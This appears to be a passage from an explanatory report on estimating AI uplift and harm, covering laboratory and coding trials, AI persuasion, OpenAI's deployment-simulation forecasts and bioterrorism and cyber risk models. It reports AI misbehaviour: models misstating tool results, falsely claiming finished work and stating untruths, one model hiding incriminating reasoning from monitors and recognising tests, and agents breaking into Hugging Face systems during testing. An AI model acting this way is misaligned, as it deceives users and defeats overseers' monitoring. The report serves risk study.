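Readers can interpret the main result as "no uplift" or as "uplift not excluded". Suppose access either has no effect or doubles the chance of completing the core tasks. If we assume, for each claim, the underlying success rate that best fits the data, four successes against five are about 2.6 times as likely under no effect as under doubling. If no effect is the only alternative, a reader who gave doubling a 10% probability beforehand should now give it about 4%, and a reader who began at 80% should still give it about 61%.

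The second reader's starting point was similar to that of specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The researchers expected 18.8% and 40.4%, based on their pilot work, and chose the number of participants accordingly. The tasks turned out to be much harder, so the trial was too small. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

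The conclusion also depends on the burden of proof. A researcher who wants to avoid false alarms assumes there is no effect unless the data contradict that, and here they do not. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse this priority because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers who claim safety to show that any effect lies below a stated limit, and they give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter. The trial would pass with that limit, since both intervals end at 2.62, but would fail if the limit were a doubling.

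Even a precise estimate would have depended on the trial's supporting factors. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and separated the work into tasks, so participants did not have to obtain materials or complete a whole project from start to finish. But they did not allow participants to get help from other people, and they limited the work to eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

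The laboratory result also concerns models from mid-2025. Randomised trials of persuasion, described below, have used models released in 2026, but they did not test laboratory work. A developer who applies the laboratory result to a newer model has to assume that whatever held novices back, such as wrong answers they couldn't recognise or a lack of manual skill, still does.

### Developers who believed they were faster

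Software development offers a clearer case in which test scores, users' beliefs and outcomes diverged. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR then randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Defining the tasks first matters because AI can lead people to submit more lines or pieces of code without getting more work done.

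| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers before starting | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured slow-down runs from 2% to 39%. By contrast, earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found large gains, and models of the time had impressive scores on programming benchmarks. The programmers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were fairly well correlated with the actual times, so poor judgement of time doesn't fully explain why they wrongly believed that AI made them faster.

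Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects, and unreliable AI output. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In preliminary work, AI agents acting alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would count some of those attempts as successes. Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for less experienced people, unfamiliar or smaller projects, or later systems.

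Later systems probably changed the result, but METR could no longer measure it well. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut time per task by an estimated 18% among ten programmers from the first trial (interval from a 38% fall to a 9% rise) and by 4% among new recruits (from a 15% fall to a 9% rise). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

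Withholding tasks from a trial can bias its result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save six hours on three of them and nothing on the others, a saving of 18% overall. If the programmer withholds two of the three tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers eight tasks and the saving is only 7.5%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it doesn't correct the bias in how they were chosen.

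METR then tried other methods, which depend more on judgement. In one analysis, it used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members' work with an AI coding tool and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR (2026) describes as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on the value of their work, rather than its speed. They reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. The 2025 trial makes it hard to put much weight on such answers.

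Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the most recent estimate, which METR made after examining internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

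The estimate for Anthropic compares two periods without randomisation, so it depends on assumptions about how fast progress would have been without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but acknowledged that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index of progress favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Readers cannot assess much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The finding is compatible with the 2025 slow-down because the two concern different systems, people and outcomes, and a company can progress faster even if AI slows some kinds of work.

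Forecasters may have underestimated the speed-up this time. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Persuasion measured in donations

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere measured charitable donations, an outcome that needs less interpretation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last one, participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, as a control, with an AI system about a neutral topic. They did not know whether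 their partner was human. Each then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

| Conversation partner | Extra donation, compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional fundraiser | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI system raised more than three times as much as the fundraisers, who came from a firm that had collected for the same charity for years. To reach the same conclusion, an experiment on attitudes would have had to assume that effects on attitudes predict effects on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects on what people think and what they do were sometimes uncorrelated in earlier work.

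The other experiments, which did measure attitudes, help explain why the AI system was persuasive. It beat champion debaters even after they had practised against it. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted it to messages of about the same length and speed as the debaters', its advantage disappeared. Because they changed this supporting factor deliberately, the result suggests that the advantage would be smaller on a platform that limits message length, which a simple comparison of AI and humans could not have shown. The researchers did not test this explanation for donations.

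The effect on donations may also be brief. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Giving a few pence to a real charity is harmless, but it is the same kind of decision a fraudster wants from a victim. Linking this result to real harm therefore takes fewer additional causal steps in a risk model than linking the result of a written test.

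| What researchers measured | What an estimate of harm must still assume |
|---|---|
| Answers from an AI system to biology questions | What people could find out anyway, whether they can use the answers, and everything in the next two rows |
| People's written plans | Whether they have the practical skill, and everything in the next row |
| Completed laboratory tasks | Access to materials, ability to combine the tasks, how many people would try, and the damage from a success |
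| Donations after a conversation | Whether targets would reply at all, how they would act with larger sums, and how many people would run such campaigns |

The remaining links can still reverse a comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold conversations of about ten minutes. If, outside a study, 1% of people would talk to a chatbot for that long and 5% would talk to a human fundraiser, the chatbot would raise about 0.2p for each person approached and the fundraiser about 0.3p. An organisation might still prefer the chatbot because it could approach far more people at little cost, but the trial did not test that assumption either.

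Measuring closer to the harm also reduces statistical precision. In the laboratory trial only nine people completed the core tasks, so the estimate for the most relevant outcome was the least precise. The intermediate steps supplied much more data, but progress through them is evidence of danger only if people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. Hong and colleagues suggest that they are, which is plausible, although the AI group's lead in the earlier steps did not produce more completions of the core tasks within eight weeks.

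### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Large trials can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to estimate the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores, with an equation of the form

*U* ≈ β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + βₙ*BM*ₙ

Each *BM* is the score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Biology, cybersecurity and other fields would each have their own equation. Developers would then need new trials only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed this approach but have not fitted the equation to any data.

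Their review contains some encouraging figures, including one series of Anthropic results on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, in which the ratio was 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. If newer models also score higher on benchmarks, an equation could describe this pattern. But drafting a plan is a relatively easy case because it resembles a written test. In the harder cases, the laboratory trial and METR's first trial, models with high scores provided little or no measured benefit.

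The equation must first of all assume that a point on a benchmark means the same for a new model as it did for the old ones. Suppose that in three past trials, models with scores of 40, 60 and 80 gave uplift of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The line through these invented results is

*U* = 0.9 + 0.005 × score

The line predicts uplift of 1.35 for a new model with a score of 90. True uplift might be lower if the developer had trained the model specifically for the benchmark. If the model could watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes, uplift might be much higher, though its written score would be the same. The line can't predict uplift above 1.4, because the maximum score is 100. A developer that ran a new trial only when predicted uplift reached 2 would therefore never run one, apart from spot checks.

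Users and the other tools available to them must stay the same too. People may learn to use AI systems more effectively, which would raise uplift at a given score. Search engines and other ordinary tools may improve, which would raise performance without the system and so lower the ratio.

At present there is also too little data to estimate the weights. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists only nine uplift ratios, from studies with different tasks and scoring methods. Participants in the laboratory trial of 153 people could switch freely between models from three companies, so despite its size the trial yields only one imprecise ratio for a mixture of models, each with its own scores.

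The weights would also have to come from trials of harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to rate tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, and to accept a substitute if results on it predict results on similar tasks well enough. Their threshold is unclear. The main text suggests that the substitute should explain at least 25% of the variation in the other results, while the appendix suggests a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6%. Either threshold would allow most of the variation to go unexplained, and the prediction from harmless tasks to the dangerous one would remain untested.

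Besides the equation, Vaccaro and colleagues call for causal theories of how AI assistance improves performance, for instance by supplying missing information or by speeding up work that people could do anyway. Such a theory could indicate when the equation's weights are likely to change. If uplift is limited by wrong answers that novices don't notice, a benchmark of accuracy on novices' own questions should predict uplift better than a benchmark of expert knowledge.

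Researchers could test the equation much as Christ tested Klein's model of the American economy. Before the next large trial, they would publish the equation's prediction and a naive prediction that uplift will be the same as in the last comparable trial. Afterward, they would check which was closer to the result.

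## Test results compared with deployed systems

No one has yet run a test like Christ's on the uplift equation, but OpenAI has run one on the rate at which an AI model misbehaves in ordinary conversations, which is easier to observe. In June 2026 the company published its Deployment Simulation method, which forecasts this rate by replaying old conversations with a new model. The method requires no theory of why models misbehave, so its record is probably the best evidence that tests can predict behaviour after release without a causal model.

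### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, using conversations drawn at random from people's use of earlier models. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user, discarded the old model's reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another AI model then graded the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or a claim to have finished work that the model had not done. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast for that kind. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with GPT-5.4 in the same way. Across four models, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

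The rate that the researchers want to forecast depends on two things:

rate in use = Σ (share of conversations of kind *k*) × (probability that the model misbehaves in kind *k*), summed over all kinds

The mix of conversations in a handwritten test can differ from the mix in deployment. An evaluator can reweight the results, as Truong and Koyejo suggest, but must first decide which kinds of conversation matter and find out how common they are. A random sample of real conversations contains each kind in roughly the right proportion, including kinds that nobody thought to list. The evaluator can then estimate the probabilities from the new model's replies to these conversations instead of inferring them from a related skill.

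Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from standard evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

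The most often quoted result covers kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), spread over three releases. OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers analysed the rest after the outcomes were known. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of these were about extremism, where the standard test had recorded no failures by any model and so could not predict a change. If smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

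The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 might correspond to a true rate of 10. The errors varied greatly, as some of the GPT-5.4 results show. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
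| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecast in the first row was right even though the rate had tripled, and extrapolating from past trends would have failed. The forecast in the last row was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

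They also compared the simulation with a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which was also Christ's first rule. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall on the measure they had chosen in advance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change, so the simulation's advantage on those rates is hard to use when deciding how far to trust a particular forecast.

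The researchers registered a first set of blind forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly outperform either the standard tests or the naive forecast. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse.

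Many of the larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Some of these differences affect old and new models alike. For instance, the simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at about 38 when the real rate was 56. OpenAI therefore prefers to compare one simulation with another, because an error that multiplies both rates equally will cancel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used such a comparison to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful responses on mental health. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. After each such improvement, it has to rebuild the record of accuracy that supports confidence in the method.

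### Users and uses that change

The simulation assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 2% of risky conversations and 0.01% of all others. If 1% of conversations are risky, the overall rate is about 30 per 100,000. If the new model is better at risky tasks and attracts more of them, which raises the risky share of conversations to 3%, the rate is about 70 per 100,000. Replaying the old conversations would still give an estimate of about 30 per 100,000.

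Between closely related models, this kind of change seems to matter less than imperfect simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But they also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the product's standing instructions may partly explain this. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

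An experiment with old public conversations gives some idea of what happens when use has changed more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of three of the rates for recent models, which is surprisingly close after two years or more. However, the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps) were about 37 times as large as for the others. The old conversations contained hardly any such work.

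Agents are also hard to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and records of similar responses, and a third model could barely distinguish its imitations from real responses. But the original conversation is a less useful guide if the model being tested takes very different actions from the model in that conversation.

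Some people change their behavior because the system or its safeguards have changed. Suppose old harmful requests are replayed to a new model, and it complies with only 1% of them. The people who wrote those requests decided whether to keep trying based on the old model's replies. If each of them now tries ten different wordings, and each wording has an independent 1% chance of success, about 10% of them will get what they want. Others may switch to a different company's model. Lucas raised the same problem about economic policy. It is most serious for misuse, because people who meet a safeguard have a reason to look for a way around it.

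Developers may adapt too. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies to AI the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how others assess them begin to work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. A developer that trained its models to satisfy the graders used in the simulation could reduce forecast misbehaviour more than actual misbehaviour. The check after release would not expose this, because it uses the same graders.

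### Failures that graders miss or samples leave out

A forecast can match the later measurement even when both are wrong. If a grader detects only half of deceptive replies, it may find 10 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, while the true rate in each is 20. OpenAI's graders detect deception partly from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which outside researchers generally cannot see.

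OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The lower count may therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less often, or that more of its misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, noticed that Astra often recognised its tests and, according to Transformer, decided that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way.

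Rare failures are also hard to measure, because a simulation may contain no examples of them. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. In a service with a billion conversations a year, the same failure would happen about 100 times. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, and then correcting for the unequal sampling. This could help a great deal, but only if someone can identify those conversations in advance. It cannot reveal a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, since no old conversation would require that ability.

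The sample also excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with business accounts, temporary chats and access through other companies' software. Someone planning a crime may well choose one of these options. Even a perfect forecast of how many bad replies occur would not measure the damage they cause.

### From more code to more software

Economists have followed AI's effects further along the chain in software development, where there are records of every stage from writing code to publishing a program. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which an early coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. A completed task is still an intermediate result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang,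 2026) covers the later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

The study compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, the latest of which can work on a task without supervision.

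| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. In four large online software stores, the number of new programs grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional programs were poor or people had not found them yet.

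They explain the pattern by a bottleneck. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review the changes and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If the two matter equally and both start at 1 (an assumption made here for simplicity), this gives

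output = [½ × (AI-assisted work)⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

Doubling AI-assisted work raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and any further increase would add less than one percentage point. Doubling both AI-assisted work and human effort would double output.

A forecaster who relied on the ratio between past effects instead of this explanation would have overestimated the rise in releases. The first generation of tools, which only suggested code as people typed, raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. At the same ratio, a 180% rise in commits would go with a 50% rise in releases, well above the 30% that Demirer and colleagues estimate. If future tools take over much of the reviewing, the effect on releases may grow relative to the effect on commits, and a forecaster who knew where the bottleneck was would have reason to expect that.

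The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt AI tools when they are about to do more work. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing adopters with developers who had been equally active beforehand, and by checking that their method did not find similar effects for tools without AI. Their data come mainly from public projects, and they could judge quality only indirectly. Still, such bottlenecks matter for misuse too, as in the earlier example of a three-step attack.

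### Harm from the tests themselves

In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems several times while developers were testing them. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came from the evaluation itself, before any release and without a malicious user. Models of deliberate misuse did not include this path to harm. With no human attackers, the first factor in Murray and colleagues' formula is zero, which makes the expected harm zero.

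These incidents show that a total based only on misuse did not estimate all the risk from developing the systems. They don't show that the misuse models had the wrong numbers, because those models concern a different kind of harm. Deployment Simulation would not have predicted the incidents either, since it forecasts behaviour after release. But a risk model that covered the hazards of testing itself could have included this path. In June, OpenAI had already given the danger of letting an unreleased model act on live systems as a reason for simulating its tools. After the incident, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and evaluation.

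### Which incidents count as AI's doing

The incidents during testing were unusually easy to attribute to AI because the developers ran the agents and had records of what they did. For most other harm, investigators may not know whether the people involved used AI, or what they would have done without it. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, but with AI they carry out 120 and use it in 80 of them. A register of incidents involving AI would list 80 attacks, but AI caused only 20 additional attacks. The register may also omit cases in which AI was decisive, for example if an attacker learned a technique from a chatbot months earlier and left no trace.

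To estimate the 20, researchers need to know how many attacks would have happened anyway. Comparing this year with last year is risky because other things change too, as they did in the phishing case. Demirer and colleagues had a better comparison because they knew which developers had adopted which tools and when, but there is no such record for criminals.

Developers could supply part of the missing information from their own monitoring, but the methods are immature. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release lagged well behind testing before it, and that even the terminology was unsettled. The EU's AI Act requires reporting of serious incidents with high-risk systems. Such reports could reveal paths to harm that nobody had considered, as the incidents during testing did.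 They would be less useful for measuring trends, because a rise in reports may only mean that more organisations have started looking for incidents.

For common harms, incident data can be used to check predictions, and modellers have begun to backtest cyber risk models against past attacks. Data on catastrophes accumulate too slowly for this. Suppose one risk model predicts a catastrophe every ten years on average and another predicts one every thousand years. A year without a catastrophe is only about 1.1 times as likely under the second model as under the first, and ten such years are less than three times as likely. A developer that must choose between the two models before its next release therefore cannot rely on incident data.

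## Risk models that turn scores into expected harm

When incident data accumulate too slowly to show how likely a catastrophe is, a developer can still estimate the likelihood by dividing the path to harm into steps and judging each step separately. Researchers have tried this for epidemics started by a lone attacker, which have never happened, and for cybercrime, which happens every day and leaves records.

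### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks what two worrying test results would imply about risk. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the second, AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The trial of novices described earlier found no such rise with models from mid-2025, so the first scenario concerns later systems.

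The risk model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = people with the training and money × share who could make the virus × share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory trial × share who try in a given year × probability that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

An epidemic here means one that causes at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. Where the table shows two values, the second applies once AI has passed both tests.

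| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack (the product) | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

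The last row adds up to a yearly chance of attack of 0.8% without AI and 5.7% with it. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to about 1.1%. His own simulations, which draw each factor from a range, give 0.15% and about 1.0%.

The arithmetic also reveals a labeling error in Righetti's report. The summary tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but a more detailed table shows that it is the share who would succeed. A reader who took the label literally would get 2.7% with AI instead of 1.1%. Readers can find such a mistake more easily in an explicit model than in a specialist's overall impression.

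Only part of the rise comes from the result of the laboratory trial. The next table adds Righetti's changes one at a time.

| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates succeed more often in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| The other two groups also succeed more often | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and other people also become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

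The trial would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the total rise. Almost half comes from the last one. Righetti reasons that more people may attempt an attack if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. This is plausible, but neither test would show whether it is true. If willingness stayed the same, the chance of an epidemic would rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The test of attack plans has no net effect on the estimate because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the additional people who get that far.

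The changes also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% keeps the central estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million keeps it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000.

### How good the inputs are

The evidence for the six factors varies greatly in quality. Statistics on degrees and household wealth give a fair idea of how many people have the training and money. To estimate persistence, which affects laboratory success, Righetti looked at past terrorist plots and even at how long people keep to diets and gym memberships. He concludes that the number of people still trying falls by about half each time the effort doubles, so of those who would spend a month on an attack, about a third would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. An AI system that helped people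 only after a year of practice would therefore add little to the risk.

Willingness to try is much harder to estimate. Past attempts with chemical, biological and similar weapons suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million STEM graduates per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests 0.1. Specialists and forecasters gave answers from 0.01 to 100. Righetti treated these answers as an upper bound because some seemed unreasonably high. His estimate of 0.03 lies between the first two figures, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also omit attempts that failed early. They show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions.

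Outsiders can only partly check other inputs. Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. Survey answers on this point fell into two clusters, so an average would have matched hardly anyone's opinion.

Righetti estimates the number of deaths from the record of natural epidemics and arrives at an average of 2.5 million. Multiplying this by the probabilities above gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. His headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results, but expected harm is an average. With AI, the 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and when results are this lopsided, the average is far above the median. If the results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies an average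 about four times the median. Using the model's own inputs, expected deaths with AI would then be above 50,000 a year.

Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five forecasters with strong records, gave their own estimates. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median number of deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The online summary, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the same two probabilities as the main result, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Righetti works.) The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasons, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

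Such wide ranges can still support some decisions. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure the American government uses in some of its planning, so 12,000 additional deaths a year amount to about $100 billion. As an invented example, suppose that safeguards would cost $1 billion a year and prevent half of these deaths. They would be worth the cost if the true number of additional deaths was above about 230 a year, or one-fiftieth of Righetti's estimate. If withholding the system entirely meant giving up medical benefits worth tens of billions of dollars, that decision would be much more sensitive to the estimate.

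### Nine models of cyberattacks

The French organisation SaferAI, whose four-factor formula for misuse appeared earlier, has applied its method to cybercrime. Its pilot study in March 2025 linked one benchmark to one factor in a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then presented nine complete risk models that estimate yearly economic damage.

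The researchers chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured common attacks and left out unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates, and cases in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine remaining scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets. Because of how the researchers selected them, a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

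For each scenario, they estimated a baseline, meaning the damage if AI gave attackers negligible help. They took figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, mostly for the previous two or three years. They then divided each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as entering a network or moving around inside it. An attack succeeds only if every included step does:

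P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous step, so the steps do not have to be independent. For example, an attacker who has entered a well-defended network is probably skilled, and so more likely than most to complete the next step.

Murray and colleagues next chose benchmarks whose scores could indicate how much AI would help. They considered more than 20 and rejected most, often for using multiple-choice questions or AI graders. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting them. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers combined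 several rankings made by a language model, and an expert checked some of the results. The risk models use the hardest task an AI system can complete as the measure of its overall ability. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on it.

Experts had to supply the link between the scores and the factors. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on one scenario, in which moderately capable attackers use ransomware against small companies. The scenario had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave final estimates. This two-round procedure is a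 form of expert elicitation, a formal way to obtain and combine probabilities from specialists.

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a curve whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is that 20 criminal groups will carry out such attacks, but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 60, with an average of 25. Each group succeeds once a year. The best guess for the damage per success is $50,000, but it could be anywhere from $20,000 to $320,000, with an average of $90,000. Multiplying the best guesses gives $1 million a year, which is less than half the expected damage of $2.25 million that the averages give.

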